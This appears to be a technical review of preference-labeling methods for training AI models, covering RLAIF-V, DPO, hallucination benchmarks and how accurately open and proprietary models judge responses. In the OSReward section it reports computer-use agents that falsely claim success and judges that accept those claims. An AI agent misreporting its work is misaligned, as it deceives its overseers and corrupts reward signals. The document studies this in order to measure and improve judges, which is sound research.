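The two datasets differ in their responses as well as their labels. Both responses in an RLAIF-V pair come from a single model, whereas those in a VLFeedback pair always come from different models and differ in style, because each model answers a prompt only once. LLaVA 1.5 7B was one of VLFeedback's twelve models, but if all were equally likely to be drawn, it wrote one of the responses in only about a sixth of the pairs. In the rest, it had to learn entirely from other models' responses.

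*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* explains why this weakens the training. The DPO loss depends on how much a response's probability has changed, not on how high it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model assigns a probability of about $10^{-20}$ to a typical response of its own and $10^{-60}$ to a preferred response of the same length written by another model. If training makes the preferred response ten billion times more probable, $\beta \log \rho(y_w)$ rises from 0 to 2.3 (with $\beta = 0.1$). Even if the rejected response's probability stays the same, the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.095, and further updates get less weight. Yet the preferred response still has a probability of only $10^{-50}$, so the model will in practice never write it.

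The labelers also had different tasks. GPT-4V rated whole responses on three scales, while the open labelers answered a yes/no question about each claim. When LLaVA-NeXT 34B also scored whole responses, its labels were almost useless for training. Training on GPT-4V's ratings lowered the hallucination rate to 37.9%, despite the less suitable responses. This suggests that GPT-4V was better at judging whole responses, although the two models used different prompts and scales.

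VLFeedback also had a broader purpose and was designed to be large. Li and colleagues found that Silkie's scores barely changed until they used about a fifth of the dataset, or some 16,000 prompts. When they used only 1,400 pairs, to match the size of the human-corrected RLHF-V dataset, perception improved but the MMHal-Bench score stayed about the same. Comparing datasets at equal size favours the one that concentrates on what the benchmark measures.

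A cleaner experiment would keep the same pairs of LLaVA 1.5 7B responses, have GPT-4V answer the same yes/no questions, and count the rejected claims in the same way. Yu and colleagues did not run this experiment. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* introduces the closest method, OPA-DPO. The model being trained writes the responses, and GPT-4V rates how badly each sentence hallucinates and corrects errors with as few changes as possible. The developer fine-tunes the model on the corrected text, so that the text becomes something the model might plausibly write, and then runs DPO.

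With 4,800 training samples, OPA-DPO reduced LLaVA 1.5 7B's hallucination rate by a further 13.26% on AMBER and 5.39% on Object HalBench compared with the best earlier method, which used 16,000 samples. That method is probably RLAIF-V, since four rounds of 4,000 prompts make 16,000 and the paper ranks RLAIF-V well ahead of the other approaches. So GPT-4V's feedback can produce better results than RLAIF-V's when the training method suits it better. This isn't a clean comparison of labelers either, because GPT-4V also had reference answers and the training loss had extra terms. Still, the 37.9% is hard to read as the limit of what GPT-4V could do as a labeler.

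### The trained model against GPT-4V

Yu and colleagues' best model is RLAIF-V 12B, the version that labels its own responses. The results below use one response per prompt, without best-of-N selection.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Size | RLAIF-V 12B | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench | detailed descriptions that mention an absent object (lower is better) | not stated | **4.5%** | 13.6% |
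| MHumanEval | responses in which people found any hallucination (lower is better) | 146 prompts | **35.6%** | 45.9% |
| AMBER | accuracy on yes/no questions about an image | over 15,000 samples in the full benchmark | **88.0%** | 83.4% |
| MMHal-Bench | responses in which GPT-4 found a hallucination (lower is better) | 96 questions | 32.3% | **28.1%** |
| MMStar | general ability with images | 1,500 questions | 40.9 | **50.4** |
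| RefoMB, overall | how often GPT-4 prefers the response to GPT-4V's | 99 prompts | 28.3% | **50%** |

The AMBER result is the least likely to be due to chance, because the benchmark is so large. However, OmniLMM 12B was already ahead of GPT-4V before RLAIF-V training, with a score of 86.5%, and the training added only 1.5 points to its lead.

On Object HalBench, GPT-4V's hallucination rate is three times as high as RLAIF-V's. This may be partly because GPT-4V tends to write detailed responses, and a longer description has more chances to include a wrong object. Length is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because GPT-4V also did worse on a measure that depends less on length, the share of individual object mentions that were hallucinated. In an earlier version of the paper, Yu and colleagues reported a share of 1.8% for RLAIF-V 12B and 7.3% for GPT-4V.

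The percentages make the gaps between the two models on MHumanEval and MMHal-Bench look larger than they are. On MHumanEval, people found hallucinations in 52 of RLAIF-V 12B's 146 responses and 67 of GPT-4V's. On MMHal-Bench, GPT-4 found them in 31 of RLAIF-V 12B's 96 responses and 27 of GPT-4V's, so GPT-4V leads by only four questions.

MHumanEval consists of the 96 MMHal-Bench questions and 50 description prompts from Object HalBench. If people had agreed with GPT-4 about the 96 questions, 21 of RLAIF-V 12B's 50 descriptions and 40 of GPT-4V's would contain hallucinations. This estimate is rough because people and GPT-4 often disagree, but it fits the Object HalBench result. RLAIF-V 12B probably hallucinates less than GPT-4V in long descriptions and about as often on shorter questions.

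GPT-4V was clearly the more capable model. It led RLAIF-V 12B by 9.5 points on MMStar, which is too large a gap to be chance on 1,500 questions. RLAIF-V training didn't cause the gap, since OmniLMM had scored slightly lower before the training. The earlier version of the paper also included LLaVA Bench, a test of conversation, description and reasoning, where GPT-4V scored 93.1 and RLAIF-V 12B scored 74.3.

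### RefoMB and its judge

Yu and colleagues built RefoMB because other hallucination tests either covered only common objects, restricted the form of the answer, or needed people to grade the answers. It has 120 images with three prompts each, covering eight skills from describing details to writing stories. They split the 360 prompts into a development set of 99 and a test set of 261.

For every prompt, GPT-4 compares a model's response with GPT-4V's. The trustworthiness win rate is based on which response GPT-4 judges to have fewer hallucinations, and the overall win rate also takes helpfulness into account. A tie appears to count as half a win, so GPT-4V's 50% is a fixed reference point, the score any model would get against itself.

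| RefoMB, RLAIF-V 12B against GPT-4V | Trustworthiness win rate | Overall win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Development set (99 prompts) | 58.1% | 28.3% |
| Test set (261 prompts) | 54.8% | 25.9% |

RLAIF-V 12B was somewhat more accurate, but GPT-4 still preferred GPT-4V's response most of the time. Chance alone could move a win rate by about 10 points in either direction with 99 prompts and by about 6 with 261, so neither trustworthiness result is conclusive by itself. The combined win rate is 55.7% over 360 prompts, just outside the range that chance would explain. That range is slightly too narrow, because prompts about the same image aren't independent.

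RLAIF-V 12B's lead over GPT-4V also varied by skill. On the 28 test prompts that involved reading text or formulas, RLAIF-V 12B won on trustworthiness only 32.1% of the time. GPT-4V was better at reading text, though it may have invented more objects.

GPT-4 judges these responses using written descriptions, averaging 706 words, rather than the images themselves. GPT-4V wrote the first drafts, using six different prompts for each image, and GPT-4 merged them. Human annotators then added missing details and corrected errors over at least three rounds, with at least two graduate students checking each description. Yu and colleagues considered having GPT-4V judge the responses directly, but found it was often wrong about which objects were present and how many there were.

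Errors in the descriptions would mostly help GPT-4V. If GPT-4V included a nonexistent object in its draft and the annotators missed the mistake, GPT-4 would treat the object as real when GPT-4V mentioned it again. If RLAIF-V 12B mentioned a real detail that GPT-4V and the annotators had missed, GPT-4 would count it as a hallucination. GPT-4 could also favour GPT-4V's style because the two models are closely related. Any such bias would strengthen the evidence for RLAIF-V's lead on trustworthiness and weaken the evidence for GPT-4V's large overall lead.

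Yu and colleagues had a person check 100 of GPT-4's verdicts on RefoMB, and the person agreed with 96. On MMHal-Bench, where GPT-4 works from short reference answers and lists of objects, the person agreed with 85. The difference is good evidence that RefoMB's long descriptions help, although a judge that is right about most pairs can still be slightly biased on close ones.

### How open the result is

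Yu and colleagues describe RLAIF-V as fully open source, but GPT-4 and GPT-4V helped to evaluate it. Outsiders can't inspect these models, and they can't repeat the RefoMB and MMHal-Bench evaluations exactly if OpenAI changes or withdraws the models. The MHumanEval and AMBER results don't have this problem, because people marked MHumanEval, and the yes/no answers in AMBER don't need a judge.

GPT-4's verdicts on RefoMB had no direct effect on the trained model because they were never used as preference pairs for DPO. At most, the scores could have influenced which version of the method Yu and colleagues kept. Some of the training prompts came from ShareGPT-4V, a dataset known for its GPT-4V captions, but RLAIF-V's own model generated the responses.

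RLAIF-V 12B hallucinated less than GPT-4V when describing images and answering yes/no questions about them. "Super GPT-4V trustworthiness" is a fair description of this narrow result, which doesn't cover reading text, general usefulness or safety.

The comparison is also old. OpenAI introduced GPT-4V in 2023, and within two years its score on Object HalBench was ordinary for a small open model. The 2025 paper on MiniCPM-V 4.5 gives 13.7% for Qwen2.5-VL 7B, close to GPT-4V's 13.6% in the RLAIF-V paper, although differences in test set-up could account for a point or two.

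### Hallucination in newer models

Results from recent tests with images are mixed. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tests two small open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, and seven proprietary ones from the GPT-5 and Gemini families. On each of the first three measures it reports, one Qwen model scores highest, the other scores lowest, and all seven proprietary models fall between them. On the first, for example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 50.14 and Qwen3-VL-8B 45.63, while GPT-5 scores 48.97 and Gemini 3 Pro 48.63. Whether a model's weights are public doesn't separate good from bad performance on these measures.

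Proprietary models clearly lead in *HalluScope* (2026), which tests how well a model can diagnose hallucinations. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 59.3 over four categories, compared with 52.1 for GPT-5, 52.2 for the older GPT-4o and 36.9 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Diagnosing hallucinations is closer to labeling than to describing, and a model can be poor at it without hallucinating more in its own descriptions. The open models tested had only 4 and 8 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the largest open models.

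For larger models there is *HalluHard* (2026), which uses text conversations of several turns instead of images. It covers legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and coding. These are some of its average hallucination rates:

| Model | Weights | Average hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | closed | 53.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | closed | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | closed | 61.9% |
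| Gemini 3 Flash | closed | 69.5% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | open | 75.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | closed | 75.9% |
| GLM-4.7 (thinking) | open | 77.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | closed | 79.5% |
| Kimi K2 (thinking) | open | 80.1% |
| GPT-5 nano | closed | 85.1% |

The best proprietary models beat every open model by roughly 14 points or more. The cheaper proprietary models were not consistently better or worse than the open ones. Gemini 3 Flash also beat every open model, but GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 did about as well as the open models, and GPT-5 nano did worse.

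Access to web search also reduced Claude Opus 4.5's rate from 60.0% to 30.2% and GPT-5.2's from 53.8% to 38.2%. Developers can connect open models to a search engine too, so part of the gap between the products people use may come from tools rather than training.

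## How accurate open and proprietary judges are now

The labelers Yu and colleagues compared in the RLAIF-V experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and newer open-weight models are much better judges. In mid-2026 the best of them came within four percentage points of the best proprietary models at deciding whether a software agent had completed its task. The gap was wider when a failed attempt looked like a success. In a 2025 test, open-weight models were also well behind proprietary ones at telling which of two responses hallucinated less.

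### How to test a judge

Testing a judge requires items with a known right answer. In most benchmarks, each item is a prompt with two responses, one of which is known to be better because people agreed it was or because only that one reaches the correct result. The judge picks a response, and its accuracy is the share of items it gets right. Guessing would score 50%. Some benchmarks have one good response and several worse ones per item, so guessing scores lower. In others, the judge sees a single piece of work and decides whether it succeeded.

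Accuracy is misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose people have checked 100 attempts at a task and found 30 successes and 70 failures. A judge accepts 25 of the successes and rejects 55 of the failures, so its accuracy is 80%. A judge that rejected everything would still score 70%. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the judge's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures. The first judge gets 83% of the successes and 79% of the failures right, so its balanced accuracy is 81%. The judge that rejects everything gets none of the successes and all of the failures right, so its balanced accuracy is 50%.

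Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which they agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each accepted and rejected in the same proportions as before but at random. In the example $p_o$ is 0.80. People accepted 30% of the attempts and the judge accepted 40%, so by chance both would accept $0.3 \times 0.4 = 12\%$ and both would reject $0.7 \times 0.6 = 42\%$. This makes $p_e$ 0.54 and $\kappa = 0.26/0.46 \approx 0.57$. $\kappa$ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the judge that rejects everything.

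The lower accuracies below aren't comparable to the 96.7% human agreement for RLAIF-V's labels. Yu and colleagues counted ties as agreement and checked ordinary training pairs, while benchmark designers usually remove ties and look for difficult items.

Accuracy also depends on the kind of judge being tested. Some judges are general models prompted with the responses and the criteria. Others are trained on preference pairs specifically to judge, and many of these are reward models that return only a score. A small trained judge can beat a much larger general model on a benchmark, but its accuracy depends partly on who labeled its training pairs.

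### Deciding whether an agent finished its task

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng et al., 2026) tested 27 vision-language models as judges of computer-use agents, which operate software by clicking, typing and running commands. Its newest proprietary judges were Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, making it the most current comparison of open and proprietary judges discussed here.

The benchmark consists of 1,019 recorded runs on websites, Android, Windows and Ubuntu by agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models. Three people independently labeled each run after reviewing all its screenshots and steps, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. In the final labels, 43% of the runs were successes. A run counted as a failure if the agent gave a correct answer without obtaining or verifying it through the software, and the judges received the same rule. Each judge saw the last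 five screenshots and the text of the agent's reasoning and actions.

Sun and colleagues also selected 284 harder runs, mostly ones on which the annotators had disagreed. About 70% of these are failures, many of which end with the agent claiming success. These are the results for some of the judges:

| Judge | Weights | Accuracy, all runs | Accuracy, hard runs | Successes accepted, hard runs | Failures rejected, hard runs | Balanced accuracy, hard runs |
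|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | 89.7% | 69.7% | 69.8% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 89.5% | 67.3% | 66.3% | 67.7% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | closed | 87.8% | 59.5% | 81.4% | 50.0% | 65.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | open | 85.9% | 54.8% | 83.7% | 42.1% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | open | 85.8% | 58.5% | 91.9% | 43.9% | 67.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | open | 74.0% | 31.4% | 97.7% | 2.5% | 50.1% |

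On the full set, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5 397B trailed Claude Opus 4.8 by just under four points and were about as accurate as GPT-5 mini. The average gap was larger, with the ten open-weight judges at 79.9% and the seventeen proprietary ones at 86.1%. Small open models account for part of this gap, and Qwen3-VL 30B had the lowest score, 69.4%. Age matters as well as size, because the large Qwen3-VL 235B did only a little better, while Qwen3.5, from a later generation, scored almost 12 points higher than the 235B model.

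On the hard runs, the two leading open judges were 11 and 15 points less accurate than Claude Opus 4.8. But Gemini 3.5 Flash was only one point ahead of Qwen3.5 397B, so a few top proprietary models were much more accurate than all the others, open or closed.

On balanced accuracy, however, Qwen3.5 397B was less than two points behind Claude Opus 4.8 and slightly ahead of GPT-5.5, because it accepted nearly every real success. It also accepted 56% of the failures, compared with 30% for Claude Opus 4.8. The failures matter more to a developer who uses the verdicts as rewards, because accepting one rewards an agent for claiming to have finished when it hadn't.

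Most of the judges were lenient in this way, and two thirds of all errors came from accepting an incomplete task. A few, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were stricter, catching more of the failures but also rejecting more of the real successes. The judges seem to have relied heavily on the agent's account of its work. When Sun and colleagues removed the text of the agent's reasoning and actions, accuracy fell by 7.2 points on average and 22.7% of the verdicts changed. Showing a different selection of screenshots changed accuracy by less than half a point. The benchmark therefore tests a model's reading of the agent's log at least as much as its ability to interpret screenshots.

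A majority vote among three judges was only about one point more accurate than the best single judge, because the best judges tended to make the same mistakes. The kappa between their verdicts was about 0.71. When a judge's output had some randomness, running it again on the same input changed 6–9% of its verdicts.

Sun and colleagues then trained two open judges, OS-Shepherd 9B and 35B, on nearly 100,000 judgments of other runs. A panel of strong models made the judgments, and the training set included only runs on which the panel largely agreed. OS-Shepherd 35B scored 85.6% on the full set, about the same as Kimi K2.5. It rejected more of the hard failures (60.1%) but also more of the hard successes. Its training specifically targeted false claims of success. Because the model was distilled from other judges, its score doesn't show that an open model could have learned the task without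 them.

According to Sun and colleagues, developers commonly look for about 90% accuracy in a judge that supplies rewards. Only the leading proprietary models came close, and only on the full set. A judge's accuracy on a benchmark may not fully carry over to the models it helps train.

### Comparing responses by separate criteria

One of two responses to a question about an image may be more complete while the other contains fewer errors. A judge that only picks an overall favourite can't represent this. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 25 models could judge such responses one criterion at a time.

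The study used 425 prompts, each with an image and two responses. Of the prompts, 299 called for an open-ended answer, such as a description, and 126 required reasoning to an answer that could be checked. Nine doctoral students in computer science labeled the items, with three students per item. They agreed fairly well, with an average kappa of 0.72 on the open-ended prompts and 0.81 on the reasoning prompts. The proprietary judges were GPT-5, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the results describe judges as of 2025.

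The table compares the best proprietary score on each criterion with the best score from a general open model:

| Criterion | Type of prompt | Best proprietary | Best open | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | open-ended | 76.1% | 73.0% | 3.1 |
| Expressiveness | open-ended | 76.2% | 71.0% | 5.2 |
| Clarity | open-ended | 68.8% | 61.9% | 6.8 |
| Reference to visual details | open-ended | 74.6% | 65.6% | 8.9 |
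| Absence of hallucination | open-ended | 75.7% | 64.1% | 11.6 |
| Logic | reasoning | 75.6% | 70.9% | 4.7 |
| Exploration of alternatives | reasoning | 84.6% | 78.0% | 6.6 |
| Reference to visual details | reasoning | 79.0% | 71.6% | 7.4 |
| Efficiency | reasoning | 88.1% | 76.2% | 11.9 |
| Absence of hallucination | reasoning | 84.2% | 70.7% | 13.5 |

In Multi-Crit, open judges trailed proprietary ones most on hallucination, for both types of prompt. This is a concern for projects like RLAIF-V, which want open labelers in order to reduce hallucination. However, Multi-Crit's judges had to compare two whole responses, while RLAIF-V's labeler checks one claim at a time. Yu and colleagues found that checking single claims made an open labeler far more accurate. The Multi-Crit result is therefore a reason to be careful when asking an open model for an overall verdict on hallucination, but it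 is weaker evidence about how well open models check single claims.

MiMo-VL 7B was the best open model on hallucination, ahead of general models ten times its size, and was also one of the smallest. The figures for hallucination in reasoning are the least certain because they appear to be based on fewer than 60 judgments.

When the criteria are averaged, the best open judge, InternVL3.5 38B, scored 65.1% on the open-ended prompts, 4.6 points below o4-mini but higher than either Gemini model. On the reasoning prompts it scored 69.8%, 11.0 points below o4-mini and about level with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

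Xiong and colleagues also counted how often a judge got every criterion right for a pair of responses. On the open-ended prompts, o4-mini did so for 32.8% of pairs and InternVL3.5 38B for 30.4%, so neither could be trusted with a full set of verdicts. On the reasoning prompts, the figures were 53.2% and 37.3%. Open judges more often let a general preference for one response decide their verdict on every criterion. When the students had preferred different responses on two criteria, for instance because one response was more logical and the other more concise, o4-mini got both verdicts right in 65.8% of cases on the reasoning prompts and InternVL3.5 38B in 47.7%.

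The way the pairs were chosen may have made the gap look smaller than it was. To find difficult pairs, Xiong and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet which response was better overall, and discarded any pair on which all three agreed. This removed many of the pairs those models found easy, and the same three were then among the judges tested on the remaining pairs.

### Small models trained to judge images

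Xiong and colleagues call *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) the first benchmark of vision-language models as judges. Open models of that period were poor judges. LLaVA-OneVision 7B, released in 2024, scores 29.6% on VL-RewardBench, a later benchmark. VL-RewardBench uses pairs of responses about images, and guessing would score 50%.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Matters*, give VL-RewardBench results for a range of models, including their own trained judge, VL-MDR:

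| Judge | Type | General questions | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | closed, general | 50.8% | 72.5% | 64.2% | 67.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | closed, general | 68.1% | 70.7% | 60.8% | 66.3% |
| InternVL3 78B | open, general | 69.6% | 52.5% | 64.4% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | open, general | 34.3% | 21.8% | 54.6% | 31.9% |
| Skywork-VL-Reward 7B | open, trained to judge | 65.8% | 79.8% | 60.9% | 73.0% |
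| VL-MDR 7B | open, trained to judge | 71.3% | 75.2% | 69.1% | 73.1% |

The newest proprietary model in the table is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, so the table doesn't show how open judges compare with current proprietary ones. It does show where the general open models of the time were weak. InternVL3 78B did as well as the two proprietary models on general questions and reasoning but trailed them by about 20 points on hallucination, a weakness that also appears in Multi-Crit.

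VL-MDR is a judge based on Qwen2.5-VL 7B. For each prompt, it predicts which three of 21 qualities, such as object counting or fairness, matter most. It then scores the response on those three and combines the scores using weights that depend on the prompt. Training for this raised the model's overall accuracy from 31.9% to 73.1% and its accuracy on hallucination from 21.8% to 75.2%.

The training data came from about 321,000 pairs in seven existing datasets, including VLFeedback and RLAIF-V. Chen and colleagues kept a pair only if three large open-weight judges all agreed with the original label. Some of GPT-4V's preferences therefore remain in the data, although open models checked them.

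On Multimodal RewardBench, which covers correctness, knowledge, reasoning, safety and questions about images, Chen and colleagues claim only that VL-MDR is competitive.

Gains like these may not carry over to a different kind of judging. UnifiedReward 7B, another trained judge, scores 62.8% on VL-RewardBench, almost twice the score of Qwen2.5-VL 7B. But on the open-ended part of Multi-Crit, a version of UnifiedReward built on Qwen2.5-VL 7B averaged 55.2%, compared with 54.4% for Qwen2.5-VL 7B itself. The best of the four trained judges in that test reached only 55.8%, well below InternVL3.5 38B. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to training data that record a single overall preference for each pair. The trained judges based on Qwen improved at judging references to visual details, but not at applying whatever criterion they were given.

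A developer could reasonably use a small trained judge for overall preferences on familiar kinds of prompts, but a larger general model looks safer for judgments on specific criteria.

### Judging text

Two benchmarks are useful for testing judges on text. JudgeBench tests whether a judge can identify the correct response in a pair, using hard questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. RewardBench 2 uses new human-written prompts and covers a wider range of qualities, including factuality, safety, staying on topic and following precise instructions.

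Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, report results on both for proprietary models, general open models and their own trained reward models. These are some of the JudgeBench scores:

| Judge | Type | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high effort) | closed, general | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100% | 86.2% |
| o1-preview | closed, general | 66.2% | 79.6% | 85.7% | 85.7% | 79.3% |
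| GPT-4o | closed, general | 50.6% | 54.1% | 75.0% | 59.5% | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | open, general | 59.1% | 82.7% | 80.4% | 92.9% | 78.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | open, trained to judge | 76.6% | 75.5% | 89.3% | 78.6% | 80.0% |

DeepSeek-R1, a general open-weight model that reasons at length before it answers, was about as accurate as o1-preview and 7.4 points behind o3-mini. It was 19 points ahead of GPT-4o, which doesn't reason this way. So in early 2025, whether a model reasoned at length mattered more for this task than whether its weights were public. The amount of reasoning also mattered, as o3-mini averaged only 74.8% at low effort.

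Skywork-Reward-V2 8B gives a score without writing out any reasoning. It beat o3-mini by 9 points on knowledge and narrowly on mathematics, but trailed it by 14 points on reasoning and 21 on coding. The coding score is imprecise because, judging from the percentages, the category seems to have only 42 pairs.

On RewardBench 2, the 8B Skywork model scored 84.1%, compared with 77.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 76.5% for Claude Opus 4, the newest proprietary model in the table. Much of its lead came from items with precise instructions, such as a required format or length, where it scored 66.2%, compared with 55.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 41.9% for Claude Opus 4. Gemini was better than Skywork on mathematics, at 81.1% against 77.6%, and both proprietary models were slightly better on questions with several equally good answers.

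Claude Opus 4 dates from May 2025. The table shows that a small open reward model could beat the general proprietary models of that time on this benchmark, but not whether one still can.

### Who labeled the data for Skywork-Reward-V2

Anyone can download Skywork-Reward-V2, but proprietary models helped make it. Liu and colleagues collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets. Fewer than 20 annotators verified a small part of them, and language models labeled others using similar human-labeled pairs as examples. The researchers then used a reward model trained on these labels to help filter the rest, leaving 26 million pairs.

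The labelers were a mixture of open and proprietary models:

| | Proprietary labelers | Open-weight labelers |
|---|---|---|
| Early rounds | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B, Qwen3 32B and 14B |
| Final stage | Deep Research, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok 4, GPT-4.1 | GLM-4.5, Kimi K2, Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-OSS 120B |

Liu and colleagues combined several models' verdicts, partly to dilute the bias of any one model. The human annotators could also consult proprietary models but had to make the final decision themselves. The reward model's success is good evidence that an open judge can be accurate, but it doesn't show that open models alone could have supplied the labels.

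Nor did the models do well without human help. Liu and colleagues had different methods relabel pairs that people had already verified, and measured how often the new labels matched:

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar labeled examples | 93% | 84% |

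The comparison is slightly unfair to people working alone, because the annotators who made the original labels could use language models. Language models alone still did worse than people alone, even though the models included strong proprietary ones. When Liu and colleagues filtered a first batch of data with language models alone, the resulting reward model improved by 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 points when people did the filtering.

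### Choosing an open judge for Apertus 1.5

Apertus 1.5 is a fully open family of models from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre CSCS. In part of its preference training, which uses DPO, the model being trained writes several responses to a prompt, and a judge scores each for helpfulness to determine which ones training should favour. In *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report choosing Qwen3.6 27B, a general open-weight model, as the judge.

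They had used Qwen3 235B for an earlier stage of the training, but it needs four machines, whereas Qwen3.6 27B fits on one. Before switching, Xu and colleagues tested both on JudgeBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, which uses pairs with small differences in content and varies how well each response is presented:

| Benchmark and category | Qwen3 235B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| **JudgeBench, average** | 77.5% | 84.0% |
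| Knowledge | 73.4% | 80.5% |
| Reasoning | 69.4% | 75.5% |
| Mathematics | 83.9% | 89.3% |
| Coding | 83.3% | 90.5% |
| **RewardBench 2, average** | 76.1% | 76.5% |
| Factuality | 80.4% | 77.9% |
| Staying on topic | 87.5% | 81.4% |
| Mathematics | 74.9% | 75.4% |
| Precise instructions | 43.1% | 45.6% |
| Safety | 94.7% | 91.8% |
| Several equally good answers | 76.0% | 87.1% |
| **RM-Bench, average** | 79.3% | 83.3% |
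| Chat | 72.6% | 77.0% |
| Mathematics | 77.3% | 84.0% |
| Code | 74.3% | 78.6% |
| Safety | 93.2% | 93.7% |

The smaller, newer model was better overall than Qwen3 235B on JudgeBench and RM-Bench. Its largest advantage on RM-Bench was on pairs where the worse response is better presented. It judged 80.9% of these correctly, against 67.9% for Qwen3 235B. This is useful because judges often reward presentation, including length. The two models' averages on RewardBench 2 are almost equal because the smaller model's large gain on questions with several good answers offsets its losses on factuality, safety and staying on topic.

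A newer model is not necessarily a good judge. Xu and colleagues also tried Qwen3.5 35B, another model newer than Qwen3 235B, and it scored only 65.5% on RewardBench 2. Developers therefore need to test a candidate judge on the qualities they care about.

Xu and colleagues did not include a proprietary judge, so their results don't show whether one would have been more accurate than the open judge they chose. The open judge's 76.5% on RewardBench 2 equals Claude Opus 4's score in the table from Liu and colleagues, and its 84.0% on JudgeBench is close to o3-mini's 86.2%. However, the scoring procedures may differ, and both proprietary models are from the first half of 2025. At most, the figures suggest that an open model small enough to run on one machine now judges text about as well as strong proprietary models did then.

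Precise instructions remain the weakest category for Qwen3.6 27B, at 45.6%. Many of these instructions don't need a judge, since a short program can check a word limit or a required format.

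## How accurate preference labels need to be

The best open judges score a few percentage points below the best proprietary ones on some tests and more than ten points below on others. The effect on a model trained on their labels depends on the kind of mistakes they make, because preference training can tolerate many random mistakes, but the model learns from consistent ones. In one well-documented case, researchers stopped using a proprietary labeler and their model's scores on standard benchmarks did not fall. Later attempts with other models were less successful, mostly for reasons that have little to do with label accuracy.

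### Random and consistent mistakes

Suppose a labeler gets a share $e$ of the pairs wrong at random, whatever the pairs contain. Each correct label pushes the model one step towards the better response, and each wrong label pushes it one step back. The average push is

$$(1-e) - e = 1 - 2e.$$

Labeling mistakes weaken the preference signal, making it harder to separate from chance variation. Chance variation shrinks only with the square root of the number of pairs, so if a fraction $e$ of the labels are wrong, a developer needs roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many pairs to make up for the mistakes.

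| Wrong labels | Average signal | Pairs needed, compared with perfect labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 1.2 times as many |
| 10% | 0.80 | 1.6 times as many |
| 33% | 0.34 | 8.7 times as many |

By this calculation, a labeler that is right 86% of the time needs about 23% more pairs than one that is right 90% of the time. The extra pairs add little expense if the less accurate labeler is cheap to run. But when RLAIF-V's open labeler gave overall scores, evaluators rejected about a third of the resulting labels, and training on the full set of those labels achieved almost nothing.

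Random mistakes also limit how firmly the model learns a preference. In DPO, let $m$ be $\beta \log \rho$ for the better response minus $\beta \log \rho$ for the worse one. If a fraction $e$ of the labels are wrong, training raises $m$ on average at a rate proportional to $\sigma(-m) - e$. This rate is $\tfrac{1}{2} - e$ at the start and reaches zero at $m = \log((1-e)/e)$. With 10% wrong labels, $m$ stops rising at about 2.2, where the model's implied preference for the better response is 90%, the same rate at which the labeler chooses it. The model therefore becomes less certain but still prefers the right response as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. This holds on average over many similar pairs. A model trained for several passes on a small dataset can also memorise individual wrong labels.

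Consistent mistakes are worse than random ones. Suppose clocks appear in 10% of the pairs, and the labeler mislabels all of those pairs because it misreads the clocks but labels the rest correctly. Its overall accuracy is still 90%, but on clock pairs $e$ is 1 and the signal is −1, so the model learns to misread clocks as efficiently as it would have learned to read them. More pairs make this worse, because the labeler repeats the mistake on every new clock pair.

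### Tülu 3 without GPT-4o's labels

Tülu 3 is an openly documented family of language models built on Llama 3. Its developers collected about 271,000 prompts and generated responses with strong models, including Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. Scoring the responses with GPT-4o cost about $10,000, or nearly four cents per prompt. The developers labeled the highest-scoring response to each prompt as preferred and a lower-scoring one as rejected. They then used DPO on these pairs to train an 8B model that could already follow instructions.

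*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) kept the prompts and the 8B starting model but removed the strong models and GPT-4o. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every preferred response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote every rejected one. No judge compared them, so the larger model's response counted as better even when it wasn't. Generating the responses took about 6% of the original computation.

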